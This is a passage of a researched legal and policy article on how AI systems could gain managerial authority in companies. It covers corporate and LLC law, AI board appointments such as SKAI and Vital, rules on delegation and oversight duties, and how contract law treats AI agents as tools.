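# Legal and practical routes by which AI systems could acquire managerial authority

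## What managerial authority is and how companies assign it

Managerial authority is the power to make decisions for an organization that it expects its other members to carry out. A chief executive who closes a factory uses it, and so does a shift supervisor who moves a packer to the loading dock. Until recently, only humans held this power. Software now ranks workers and sets their targets, and AI systems can take on longer and less routine work. This raises the practical questions of how an AI system could come to hold managerial authority and whether anybody would have to decide to give it.

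### Authority as acceptance

Most later writers on authority start from the account that the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon gave in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Simon contrasted employment with a sale. A sales contract fixes in advance what the seller will provide, whereas an employee accepts a wage and lets the boss decide later what the employee will do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes Simon's definition, under which a boss has authority over a worker if the worker permits the boss to select the worker's behavior. Workers give this permission only within limits, which Simon called the "area of acceptance". For example, a packer will pack whatever comes down the belt but will probably refuse to paint the manager's house.

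On this account, authority depends on whether people obey. A manager whose instructions everybody ignores has a title but little authority. Advice differs from authority because a consultant's recommendation changes what a firm does only once somebody with authority adopts it.

Simon's test is also based on the worker's conduct and does not specify who or what must issue the instruction. A worker who walks to whichever shelf a handheld scanner displays is acting on a decision they did not make. It is less clear whether the scanner therefore has authority over the worker, since the worker accepts the instruction as the employer's.

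### The chain of authority in a corporation

The law recognizes two kinds of person. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A corporation can do all three, as the textbook chapter *Corporate Powers and Management* explains, but it cannot be imprisoned. Ordinary software is neither. It is property that a company owns or licenses.

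A corporation cannot think or sign anything by itself, so the law has to settle who acts for it. Delaware law is the usual example. Most of the largest US companies are incorporated there, and other states have equivalents of its central rule.

Shareholders own the corporation but have no right to run the business from day to day. They elect the directors, and under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. They also vote on fundamental changes such as a merger. A law-school text on Open Casebook notes that shareholders do not run the company, although people like to think they do.

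The board of directors manages the company's business or directs others who do, unless the corporate statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. Every director must be a natural person. The board normally acts by majority vote. It can delegate many of its powers to committees, but only directors can sit on them, and a committee cannot change the company's bylaws.

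Officers, such as the chief executive, come next. The statute leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws and to board resolutions, so a chief executive's power to sign a lease or cancel a product traces back to something the board did and can undo. This is delegation in the ordinary sense: handing over a decision while keeping the right to take it back. (Aghion and Tirole use the word more narrowly, for a transfer that the superior cannot overrule.)

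Company law has almost no rules about managerial authority below the level of the officers. A site manager's authority comes from a job description, a spending limit, the staff handbook and a good deal of custom. Typically the site manager can set shifts and issue warnings but cannot change the company's pay scales. Workers decide whatever their instructions leave open, which is a lot in some jobs but may be almost nothing in a warehouse.

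### Duties, and the looser rules of the LLC

Directors and officers hold their powers on the company's behalf, and the law enforces this through fiduciary duties, which in Delaware are loyalty and care. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state government's website, describes loyalty as acting in good faith in the corporation's best interests. A director may not trade on the company's secrets or have the company break the law for profit.

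The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before making a decision. They may rely on subordinates, but they should read what management gives them critically and "not accept it blindly". A court judging whether they did so will consider how much time they had with the information and how closely they examined it. But judges generally step in only for gross negligence, and a company's charter can spare directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

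The limited liability company, or LLC, is a US business form that leaves most of these arrangements to a private contract, the operating agreement. Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* allows that contract to be written, oral or implied. The owners, called members, manage the company, with votes in proportion to their share of the profits, unless the agreement provides for a manager. The manager can be any "person", which the act defines to include corporations, trusts and other LLCs as well as human beings. A Delaware LLC can therefore have another company as its only manager, although a Delaware corporation cannot have a company on its board.

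Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's manager may also delegate any or all of its powers to other persons, irrevocably if the delegation says so, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. Delaware courts apply corporate law's fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to managers where the members have not restricted them, according to the law firm Weil's note *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*. But the members can reduce or eliminate those duties, under a provision reproduced by FindLaw (current to January 2026). An LLC would therefore offer much more flexibility than a corporation to anyone who wanted to build a company around software.

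### Formal and real authority

One person or group may have the right to make a decision while another actually makes it. Aghion and Tirole call the right *formal authority* and the effective control over decisions *real authority*, and they point out that the two are separated throughout the corporate hierarchy. Shareholders have limited control over the board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

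Their explanation is mainly about information. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better to approve the subordinate's decision, because a change made in ignorance will probably make things worse. Lack of time has the same effect. One of their examples is a company director who gets involved only when the annual report arrives, and by then can do little except approve it. In these cases nobody disobeys, and the organization chart doesn't change.

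Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with careers and preferences of their own. Their distinction between formal and real authority also applies to software, even if software has no preferences, when a superior signs what he or she lacks the time or knowledge to check. The duty of care can be read as an attempt to make directors, who hold formal authority, exercise real authority as well, though the gross-negligence standard makes this a fairly loose requirement.

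### Four degrees of handing over a decision

Software can enter a decision at several points. Four degrees cover most cases:

1. *Software advises.* It supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides.
2. *Software proposes a default.* It fills in the decision, which takes effect once a person confirms it.
3. *Software decides subject to veto.* Its decision takes effect unless a person stops it.
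4. *Software decides without review.* Its decision takes effect and nobody checks it first.

The step from a default to a veto looks small, but it reverses what happens when a busy manager does nothing.

A dismissal at an Amazon warehouse is a realistic example that involves all four. For *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers in the company's UK network. Workers who handle stock must keep up a "rate", a number of items per hour. Amazon told a parliamentary committee that it bases site targets on the average speed of the site's employees over the previous four weeks. Managers use a program called ADAPT to track each worker's performance and record good and bad marks. Workers reported that three bad marks bring a formal warning, and an Amazon policy executive acknowledged to the same committee that the company can fire people for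 "three productivity flags on the system".

Suppose a packer, Dana, has packed below the required rate for weeks, partly because of a stomach illness. One worker told the researchers that three or four trips to the toilet can easily add up to an hour of recorded idle time. Suppose also that the company lets Dana's supervisor dismiss people.

**Software advises.** The program shows the supervisor a chart of Dana's rate and idle time. The supervisor talks to her, learns about the illness and decides what to do. The company has lent him formal authority, and he also has most of the real authority. He has lost a little of the real authority because he chose to talk to Dana rather than one of her colleagues based on the scanner's counts, which don't include illness.

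**Software proposes a default.** The program puts Dana on a list for dismissal and drafts the letter, and the supervisor has to confirm it. He still has formal authority, but he keeps real authority only if he looks into each case. If he has forty names and one afternoon, he will confirm nearly all of them, and in effect the program has chosen who is dismissed. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers* describes internal Amazon pages on how the software "automatically" identifies workers for "termination". Amazon's public position also fits this degree. In a statement in Basic Income Today's *Amazon's warehouse-worker tracking system can automatically pick people to fire*, the company said that a supervisor must agree to any firing and deliver the news, and that the worker can then appeal to a group of peers or to the site's general manager.

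**Software decides subject to veto.** The program sends Dana's dismissal letter on Friday unless her supervisor stops it. He still has the formal power to keep her in her job, but the program has the real authority in every case he doesn't open, for example because he is on leave that week. A lawyer for Amazon described something close to this in a letter to the US National Labor Relations Board. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) quoted the letter as saying that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity "without input from supervisors", and that one site had fired "hundreds" of people for missing quotas in about a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process, and then disowned the lawyer's account of the system as an error, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that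 it fires workers by robot*. The public documents do not show which account was right. Both allow a supervisor to stop a dismissal, so the dispute is over what happened when the supervisor did not intervene.

**Software decides without review.** Dana's badge stops working on Monday, and she receives a message giving the reason. Her supervisor now has neither kind of authority over her job. The program still has no formal authority, because Dana's contract is with the company and the company dismissed her. The company's officers no longer take any part in deciding about Dana, but they have kept the right to decide about the program and could switch it off tomorrow.

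People can disagree about how much of the real authority in this last case belongs to the program. If an operations team wrote the rule "three flags and out", that team more or less decided Dana's case in advance, and the software applied the rule as a clerk would. This reading gets weaker as the software does more of the judging. When the target moves with last month's average, or a model weighs the evidence in ways its designers could not have predicted, no person has decided that somebody like Dana should be dismissed.

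California has written part of this scale into law. Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. This requirement rules out dismissal without review, and presumably also arrangements in which a human holds a veto but never uses it. A supervisor who routinely confirms the system's decisions without checking them would also seem to fall short.

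### Routes to managerial authority

Dana's case involves no AI system with a job title, and a title is only one of the ways in which such a system could gain managerial authority. The main routes are:

- appointment, where a company names an AI system as a director or officer;
- delegation, where a board or an officer hands decisions to an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as sending orders or payments and does not only give advice;
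- control of a legal entity, where the founding documents of an LLC or a similar body tie its actions to what a program decides;
- management of workers by software, as in the warehouse;
- approval that has become a formality, where people keep the right to decide and in practice stop using it.

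## Whether an AI can be appointed director or officer

Appointment would be the most direct route to managerial authority, because an office comes with powers that everyone in the company already recognizes. Company law in the main jurisdictions almost completely bars AI systems from board seats, but the rules for officers have more gaps. Companies have nevertheless announced AI "board members" and an AI "chief executive", though these titles usually carried much less power than the headlines implied.

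### Who may be a director

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company may add other qualifications for directors, but nothing in the section lets it waive this one.

German law adds a condition for directors of the GmbH, its private limited company: "Only a natural person of full legal capacity may be a director" (translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). In *Robots in the Boardroom*, a 2017 study of AI and company law, Möslein points out that the same restriction covers the management boards of stock corporations. Möslein also mentions a European Union rule that members of a bank's management body must be of "sufficiently good repute", which would be hard for a machine to acquire.

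India's *Companies Act, 2013* requires a board "consisting of individuals as directors", which is the main barrier to appointing an AI. At least one director must also spend 182 days of the financial year in the country. The lawyer Jenil Jain, in Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, argues that this residence rule makes sense only for a human being. That is true, but only one director has to meet it, so the rule alone would not keep software out of the other seats. Jain also identifies a practical obstacle, since every director needs an identification number, which people obtain through Aadhaar, the national identity system.

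The United Kingdom has looser rules. Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires "at least one director who is a natural person", and according to the Act's official notes, any legal person, including another company, can fill the other seats. The government can order a company with no human director to appoint one within one to three months, and ignoring the order is an offence.

In 2015 Parliament went further and voted to add section 156A to the *Companies Act 2006*. The section would make the appointment of any director who is not a natural person void, and usually a crime, though ministers could allow exceptions. The ban is not yet in force, although Jain treats it as if it were. According to Mondaq's guide for companies, *Directors and ECCTA 2023*, the government has yet to set a start date.

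The British gap is of limited help to software because an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot take even the spare board seat that a company can. Somebody would have to appoint a company as director and let software steer that company, an arrangement that would depend on the company's founding documents, not on appointing the software. Registration is also becoming harder. Since November 18, 2025, directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the UK's company registry, as Birketts' *Identity verification rules now in force* explains, although the checks on companies that serve as directors will start later.

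### Who may be an officer

Officers run the company under the board, and the wording of the rules on who can be an officer varies by state. Nevada has the clearest rule, which *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?* (Bishop, 2023) quotes as "All officers must be natural persons". The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, imposes the same requirement by having the board elect "individuals" and defining an individual as a natural person.

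California's statute provides that the same "person" may hold any number of offices and, in a separate section, that "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. Bishop's argument depends on the word "includes", which California courts usually read as widening a definition, so that the listed items are examples and others may also qualify. Bishop suggests that if a court read the section that way, "perhaps a President AI is a possibility".

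This is a weak basis for appointing an AI. The list is open-ended, but a court would still have to find that software belongs on a list of persons, when the law otherwise treats it as something persons own. Delaware's section on officers, like California's, does not specify a "natural" person; it refers to "the same person" holding several offices. Möslein concludes more modestly from these statutes that a company, acting through a human representative, could serve as an officer of another company.

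The gap may not matter much in practice. Within the legal limits on delegation, a board could have an AI system set prices or approve orders without calling it a vice president. The title would mainly add confusion about who is accountable for the result.

### What the announced appointments amounted to

An algorithm called Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law, although the press reported in 2014 that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, had named it to its board and given it a vote on investments. Möslein found that Vital searched data on life-science companies for patterns and helped the firm approve two investments, in Insilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals. A collaborator at the firm admitted that it was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's founding partner, later told a journalist that the human directors treated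 it as a board member "with observer status", which lets the holder attend board meetings but not vote.

However, Jain reports that the firm's managing partner said it would make no investment without Vital's sign-off. If the partners kept to that, Vital had something close to a veto, though they could stop respecting it at any time. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Vital would have held some real authority over investments but no formal authority.

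In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, announced that Tang Yu, an AI system presented as a virtual woman, had become rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. This was an officer's title, not a board seat. The duties the company listed were mostly support work, such as speeding up workflows and supplying data for daily decisions.

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, described its AI's role more exactly. In February 2024, IHC (2024) announced that Aiden Insight, a system the technology company G42 was building with Microsoft's collaboration, would fill the new position of AI observer and attend board meetings "as a non-voting observer". After Aiden's first meeting, on May 6, 2024, IHC reported that the system had broken down the group's performance figures and proposed a plan for cutting costs, which a consultant with about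 the same legal standing could also have done.

The hardest case to dismiss comes from Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, whose only shareholder is the government. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI, a system based on a Kazakh language model, as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". The fund had loaded SKAI with the board's decisions from 2008 onward.

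Other records support the claim that SKAI has a seat. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists seven people and SKAI as the board's eight members and gives SKAI's joining date as September 26, 2025. Kazakhstan's stock exchange also seems to have counted SKAI. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) put the board at eight "people" that December, a total that is correct only if SKAI is included. However, the fund reports four independent directors and labels four of the humans as independent, so it does not seem to count SKAI as independent, despite how the announcement described it.

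What SKAI does as a board member is less clear. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first meeting. SKAI reported that the fund had bought 721 billion tenge worth of goods from domestic producers in the first nine months of 2025, 75% more than in the same period of 2024, and would comfortably beat its plan for the year. The account doesn't mention a vote by SKAI or anyone else. Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

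Neither the fund's announcement nor its list of directors cites a provision of Kazakh law that allows software to vote, and a court might refuse to count SKAI's vote if somebody challenged it. But hardly anyone is in a position to challenge it, because the government owns all the shares and chooses the directors, and the prime minister chairs the board. SKAI is therefore a weak precedent for a company with outside shareholders, who could sue over a decision that passed by one vote. It does show that an owner with full control can give an AI system a seat and a nominal vote without much resistance.

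### The case for allowing it

Two law review articles argue that American law should permit what Samruk-Kazyna announced. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes letting each corporation decide whether to have AI directors, organizations as directors, or neither. Daeenabi argues that AI directors could bring benefits that humans cannot, and that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail. Daeenabi also finds the requirement hard to reconcile with freedom of contract, since the law should have a good reason before it stops shareholders from choosing the board they want.

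In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) proposes that AI serve only alongside human directors, but with full decision-making authority. Kelley also describes ways to achieve part of this under current law: a power of attorney, a company that acts as a "wrapper" for the AI, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it.

Two of these look doubtful for a board under Delaware's statute. A wrapper company cannot take a board seat because, like the software inside it, it is not a natural person. The statute lets a company move the board's powers elsewhere through its certificate of incorporation, but does not mention the bylaws. Even then, the powers go to a "person or persons", which might cover another company but presumably not a program. A wrapper has better prospects as an officer or as the manager of an LLC.

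The argument for allowing directors who are not natural persons is older than the current interest in AI. The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson proposed letting firms, which they call board service providers, serve on a company's board or, preferably, as the whole board. In a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017), Bainbridge complained that the rule requiring directors to be natural persons "forecloses a valuable opportunity to experiment". He noted that the UK did not restrict companies from serving as directors until the Companies Act 2006.

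Supporters of AI directors can borrow part of this argument. If the rule has no good justification for excluding a professional firm, the fact that directors have always been human doesn't justify excluding software either. But a board service provider is a legal person with money, a reputation and employees. Shareholders could sue it, and the people inside it could lose their jobs or go to prison. An AI system offers none of these safeguards unless the law makes somebody answerable for it, and the main task for the proposal is then to decide who that is. The British example can also be used against AI directors, since Parliament first restricted the appointment of companies as directors and then voted to ban it.

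### Liability, punishment and judgment

The law controls directors largely through what they stand to lose. Möslein objects that these controls would not work on a machine. A director who fears a damages award takes more care, but an AI system has no money to lose. Performance pay would fail for the same reason. Möslein grants that a machine might be less likely to divert the company's money for personal gain, because it has no use for the money.

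That concession needs a qualification, because whoever builds and runs the system does have interests. Jain makes this point about bias, which comes from whoever built or trained the model. SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio, so one member of the board depends on a business that the board is supposed to oversee. Nobody has suggested that this affected SKAI's output. Still, the duty of loyalty would have to cover the supplier and the operator to be effective, and the present rules do not target them.

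The strength of the liability objection depends on how many board seats AI systems hold. As long as most of the directors present are human, a motion needs at least one human vote to win a majority, and the humans who vote for it remain answerable. The objection therefore applies less to Kelley's mixed board than to a board made up entirely of AI systems, where none of the voters would have anything to lose. Human directors also have less to lose than the objection assumes if the company's charter exempts them from damages for carelessness.

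Criminal punishment is a harder obstacle to appointing an AI director. Jain explains that Indian courts establish a company's criminal intent from the state of mind of the people who direct it. Some offences carry prison terms for the officers responsible. Jain argues that an AI director would leave a "vacuum", because it would be nominally responsible but could not form the intent that the offence requires. Indian courts have recognized unusual legal persons, including Hindu deities, but Jain notes that these always act through an identified human, who bears the responsibility.

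Existing law may be enough to identify that human. India's act extends liability to anyone whose advice or instructions the board is accustomed to follow. Jain reads this as covering the people who configured the system, deployed it or habitually deferred to it. That seems plausible for someone who controlled the output, but less so for an engineer who set up the software and never dealt with the board. Jain would rather formally recognize AI systems as non-voting observers and make a named human director accountable for each one.

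The third objection is that AI lacks judgment, and it has held up least well. Möslein relied on economists who held that machines were good at prediction, while humans had to judge what matters to an organization and what could go wrong. In 2017 it was reasonable to write that AI would be unable to make such judgments for the foreseeable future. Today's systems can set out the costs and benefits of a merger at length, so a blanket claim that they cannot weigh them is hard to defend.

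Jain's version applies even to a highly capable AI system. Courts reviewing a business decision ask whether the directors honestly believed that it served the company. According to Jain, an AI system has no belief a court could call honest or self-interested, however good the decision was. A supporter could reply that courts might examine the system's records and test how it behaves in similar cases, which they can hardly do with a human director. But this would be a new kind of review, and somebody would have to write its rules before the first AI director took office.

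### Bills and laws against AI office-holders

Some US legislators want to prohibit such appointments in advance. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), introduced by Representative Thad Claggett, would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any attempted appointment. The bill would also deny AI systems legal personhood and the right to own property. Its definition of AI includes programs that follow fixed rules, so it would probably cover an algorithm like Vital.

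The Ohio ban would change little for directors, since software cannot meet the existing requirement that they be natural persons. It would matter more for officers and LLC managers, because existing statutes place fewer limits on who can fill those roles. The bill also makes the owner or user who directed the AI responsible for the harm it causes, and requires owners to keep it under proper oversight.

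The bill had three hearings in a House committee, on October 21, November 4 and November 13, 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) page lists no vote. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified for the bill, and TechNet, a technology industry association, testified against it. If the bill does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

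Missouri's HB 1462 contains nearly the same ban. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* summary, if an AI system causes significant harm, a court could also hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary that it had deliberately left without enough money to pay damages. Ohio's bill has a similar provision.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted shorter laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and inanimate objects. These laws do not deal with company offices, but a similar law in California would defeat Bishop's argument, because a court could no longer treat software as one of the "persons" who may hold an office.

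Bans on appointment leave it unclear how the law treats software that does a manager's work without the title. The Amazon program that flags packers for dismissal holds no office, so there is no appointment for a legislature to void. Ohio's bill forbids AI to "serve as" a manager, and a court could perhaps read those words broadly enough to cover such a program. But the bill also requires oversight of AI systems whose outputs affect "human welfare, property, or public safety", so its drafters evidently expected companies to keep using such systems.

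## Delegating company decisions and contracting power to software

A board can let an AI system make decisions without appointing it to any office. It can instruct staff by resolution to let the system choose suppliers or set prices, and it can revoke the resolution later. Company law governs how much directors can delegate in this way without neglecting their duties, while contract law governs whether the software's deals bind the company. Because these are separate questions, a company may have to pay for an order that its board should not have let software place.

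### What a Delaware board can hand over

Delegation in a Delaware corporation rests on section 141(a), which lets others manage the business "under the direction of" the board and does not limit who or what they may be. But software fits none of the categories in the rest of the statute. It cannot be a director, so it cannot join a board committee. It is not an officer, because officers are at least persons of some kind. Section 142 requires every corporation to have enough officers to sign stock certificates and record the minutes. Software is not an employee either, because an employee is somebody who has a contract with the company.

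This matters less than it might seem, because companies have always used equipment under the board's direction. When a supermarket's computer reorders milk, the board has delegated purchasing to the executive who uses the computer, not to the computer itself. A Delaware court would probably treat an AI agent the same way and examine whether the board acted properly in letting the executive use it.

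The Delaware Code sets some fixed limits on delegation. For example, a board committee cannot approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote. If a committee of directors lacks that power, a program its members chose presumably lacks it too.

A provision on written consents comes closer to letting software trigger a board decision. Directors can act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, and each can make the consent take effect when a future event happens, up to 60 days later. The provision does not restrict the kind of event, so all the directors of a retailer could sign a consent on Monday to buy a warehouse, effective if a pricing model's estimate falls below a certain figure. The model's estimate would determine whether and when the purchase goes ahead, but the directors would have chosen the warehouse and the figure, and any of them could revoke the consent before the event.

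### Relying on advice from software

Most boards will first use AI for advice. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information that officers, employees or board committees present to them. It also protects reliance on information from "any other person" if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's expert competence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) gives accounting firms, investment banks and compensation consultants as typical examples.

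An AI system is not a person, so directors could hardly claim it as their expert. A stronger argument is that its output counts as a company record once it is in the company's files, although no court seems to have settled this. More commonly, the finance chief will present the model's forecast, and the directors will argue that they relied on the finance chief. The section's conditions about competence and careful selection apply, on their wording, only to the "other person". Directors may therefore have to meet fewer legal conditions to rely on a model's forecast when an officer presents it than when a consultant does.

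Good faith remains a condition, and *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) suggests how an officer's presentation could fail. The directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, based mostly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the talk as a report because the chief executive barely knew the terms of the deal. An officer who presents a model's valuation without being able to explain where it came from is in a rather similar position.

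The section protects directors who base a decision on advice, so it does not obviously protect them when software makes the decision.

### When delegation becomes abdication

The leading case on how much authority a board can delegate is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had an employment agreement that made him responsible for the company's general management. If he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could leave and collect a very large payment. A shareholder, Grimes, argued that the cost would deter the directors from doing their job, and that they had therefore in effect given up that job.

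The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors cannot abdicate their duty to manage, but it found no abdication here. It treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgment like any other, and reasoned that nearly every significant contract limits what a board can do later. The board could still override the agreement, though doing so might have been expensive.

On this test, letting an AI agent run a large part of a company's operations would probably be lawful if the directors understood what they were doing and could switch it off. The test is much easier to pass on paper than in practice. If a company dismisses its purchasing staff after the software takes over, the board keeps the formal right to take purchasing back, but for some months nobody could do the work. *Grimes* suggests that a court would accept this as a consequence of a business decision. In Aghion and Tirole's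 terms, Delaware's rule on abdication protects the board's formal authority but does little to protect its real authority.

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, was stricter in the *Moelis* litigation. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company had signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. According to Quimbee, the agreement required the board to get his approval before taking virtually any action, gave him control over who sat on its committees and essentially let him choose most of the directors. A pension fund that held shares sued in 2023, and the court held in February 2024 that many of these terms violated section 141(a).

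The court first separated agreements about how a company governs itself from ordinary commercial contracts, which can also constrain a board but seldom raise a problem under section 141(a). For governance agreements, it then applied an older test of whether the terms remove the directors' duty to use their own judgment "in a very substantial way". A subscription to purchasing software looks like an ordinary commercial contract, but a contract that requires the board to follow the software's recommendations on strategy looks much more like a governance agreement, whatever its title.

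The legislature responded within months with section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024. It lets a corporation make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a), as a note on Mondaq explains. The Chancery judge had suggested that the General Assembly could enact a provision on what stockholder agreements can do, according to Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*.

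Section 122(18) does not mention software, and a supplier that neither owns shares nor plans to buy any cannot use it. Software could still gain influence indirectly, because a company can now give a large stockholder a veto over its budget, and the section does not prevent the stockholder from letting a program decide when to use the veto. The board would then need the approval of a program it had neither chosen nor tested.

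On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund filed its complaint nearly ten years after the parties signed the agreement, and the court did not decide whether the terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). It did hold that terms at odds with section 141(a) would be voidable rather than void, so they stand unless somebody challenges them successfully (Stark, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*, 2026). Saul Ewing puts the period for suing in that case at three years. By the same reasoning, an excessive delegation to software might become hard to attack because no shareholder noticed it in time.

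### Independent judgment in the United Kingdom

Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. Directors do not breach this duty by following an agreement the company has properly made or by acting in a way its constitution authorizes. They can also take advice, as long as they make up their own minds.

The model articles, the default constitution for companies that do not write their own, let directors delegate their powers to any "person or committee" on whatever terms they think fit, and revoke the delegation at any time. As in Delaware, an AI agent is not a person, so the natural reading is that the directors delegate to a manager who uses the agent.

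A British director who always votes as a program recommends, without thinking, is probably in breach of section 173 even if every vote turns out well. Delaware has no separate duty in these words, and a shareholder there would have to argue that the director was grossly negligent or acted in bad faith. The British duty may be hard to enforce in practice, because a director who reads the program's reasoning and agrees every time looks much the same from outside as one who has stopped reading.

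### The duty to supervise

A board remains responsible after it validly delegates authority. In Delaware, this continuing duty is named after *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them important information, including information about legal compliance.

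The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. The court treated either failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so a charter provision that shields directors from damages for carelessness does not protect them. However, shareholders have to show bad faith, and for years their claims nearly always failed.

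*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that lawsuits against directors for failing to oversee their company can succeed. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for learning about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was the central legal risk for a company that sold only ice cream. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility.

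These cases suggest that directors who delegate decisions to software should know which legally sensitive ones it makes, such as whom the company lends to or how it disposes of chemicals. They should receive regular reports on those decisions and follow up on warnings. The reports also need a source other than the software. At Blue Bell, managers did not pass bad news on to the board, and the board could be similarly uninformed if an AI agent makes the decisions and also writes the only summary of them. One remedy would be for internal auditors to check a sample of the decisions.

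The *Caremark* duty mainly concerns breaches of the law, though, and Delaware courts have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risk. A *Caremark* claim would probably fail if an AI agent lost a lot of money through lawful but foolish purchases.

British courts have described a somewhat broader duty. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million in unauthorized trades. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court held that directors can delegate to competent people and trust them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and maintain enough knowledge of the business to do so. Several of Leeson's superiors had not understood how his trading could make the profits he reported. The ruling should probably concern a board that cannot explain why its trading software is profitable.

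### Why the law treats a program as a tool

Outsiders who receive an order from a company seldom know what its board has resolved, but they need to know whether the order binds the company.

The term "AI agent" causes some confusion here. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can make contracts for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Software cannot agree to this relationship in the legal sense, and nobody can sue it for disloyalty. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, therefore treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". (In *Mobley v. Workday*, an employment case about hiring software, the alleged agent is the software company and not its program.)

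Under the tool theory, a company cannot escape a contract its software made by arguing that the software lacked authority. If a human buyer exceeds a spending limit, the company can at least argue that the buyer lacked authority, and the supplier must answer that the company made the buyer appear to have it. That argument is unavailable when software exceeds the limit, because the theory treats the software not as an agent but as a means of sending the company's own message, much as a letter is the company's own even if a faulty printer added a zero.

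The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which Delaware and nearly all other US states have adopted, supports this approach. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review, but it does not make the program an agent in the ordinary legal sense. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The statute attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments give the example of a computer that someone has programmed to order goods within set parameters. The comments do not address orders outside those parameters. They add that AI might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and leave it to the courts to adapt.

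The act's rule on errors mostly helps people dealing with a company's program. Someone who makes a mistake, such as ordering 100 chairs instead of 10, can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct it and they act promptly. The company has no equivalent right when its program makes a mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 as a template for national legislation, which has no force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. This would give companies a limited way out of unexpected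 contracts made by their software, while protecting suppliers who had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Mistakes and false statements

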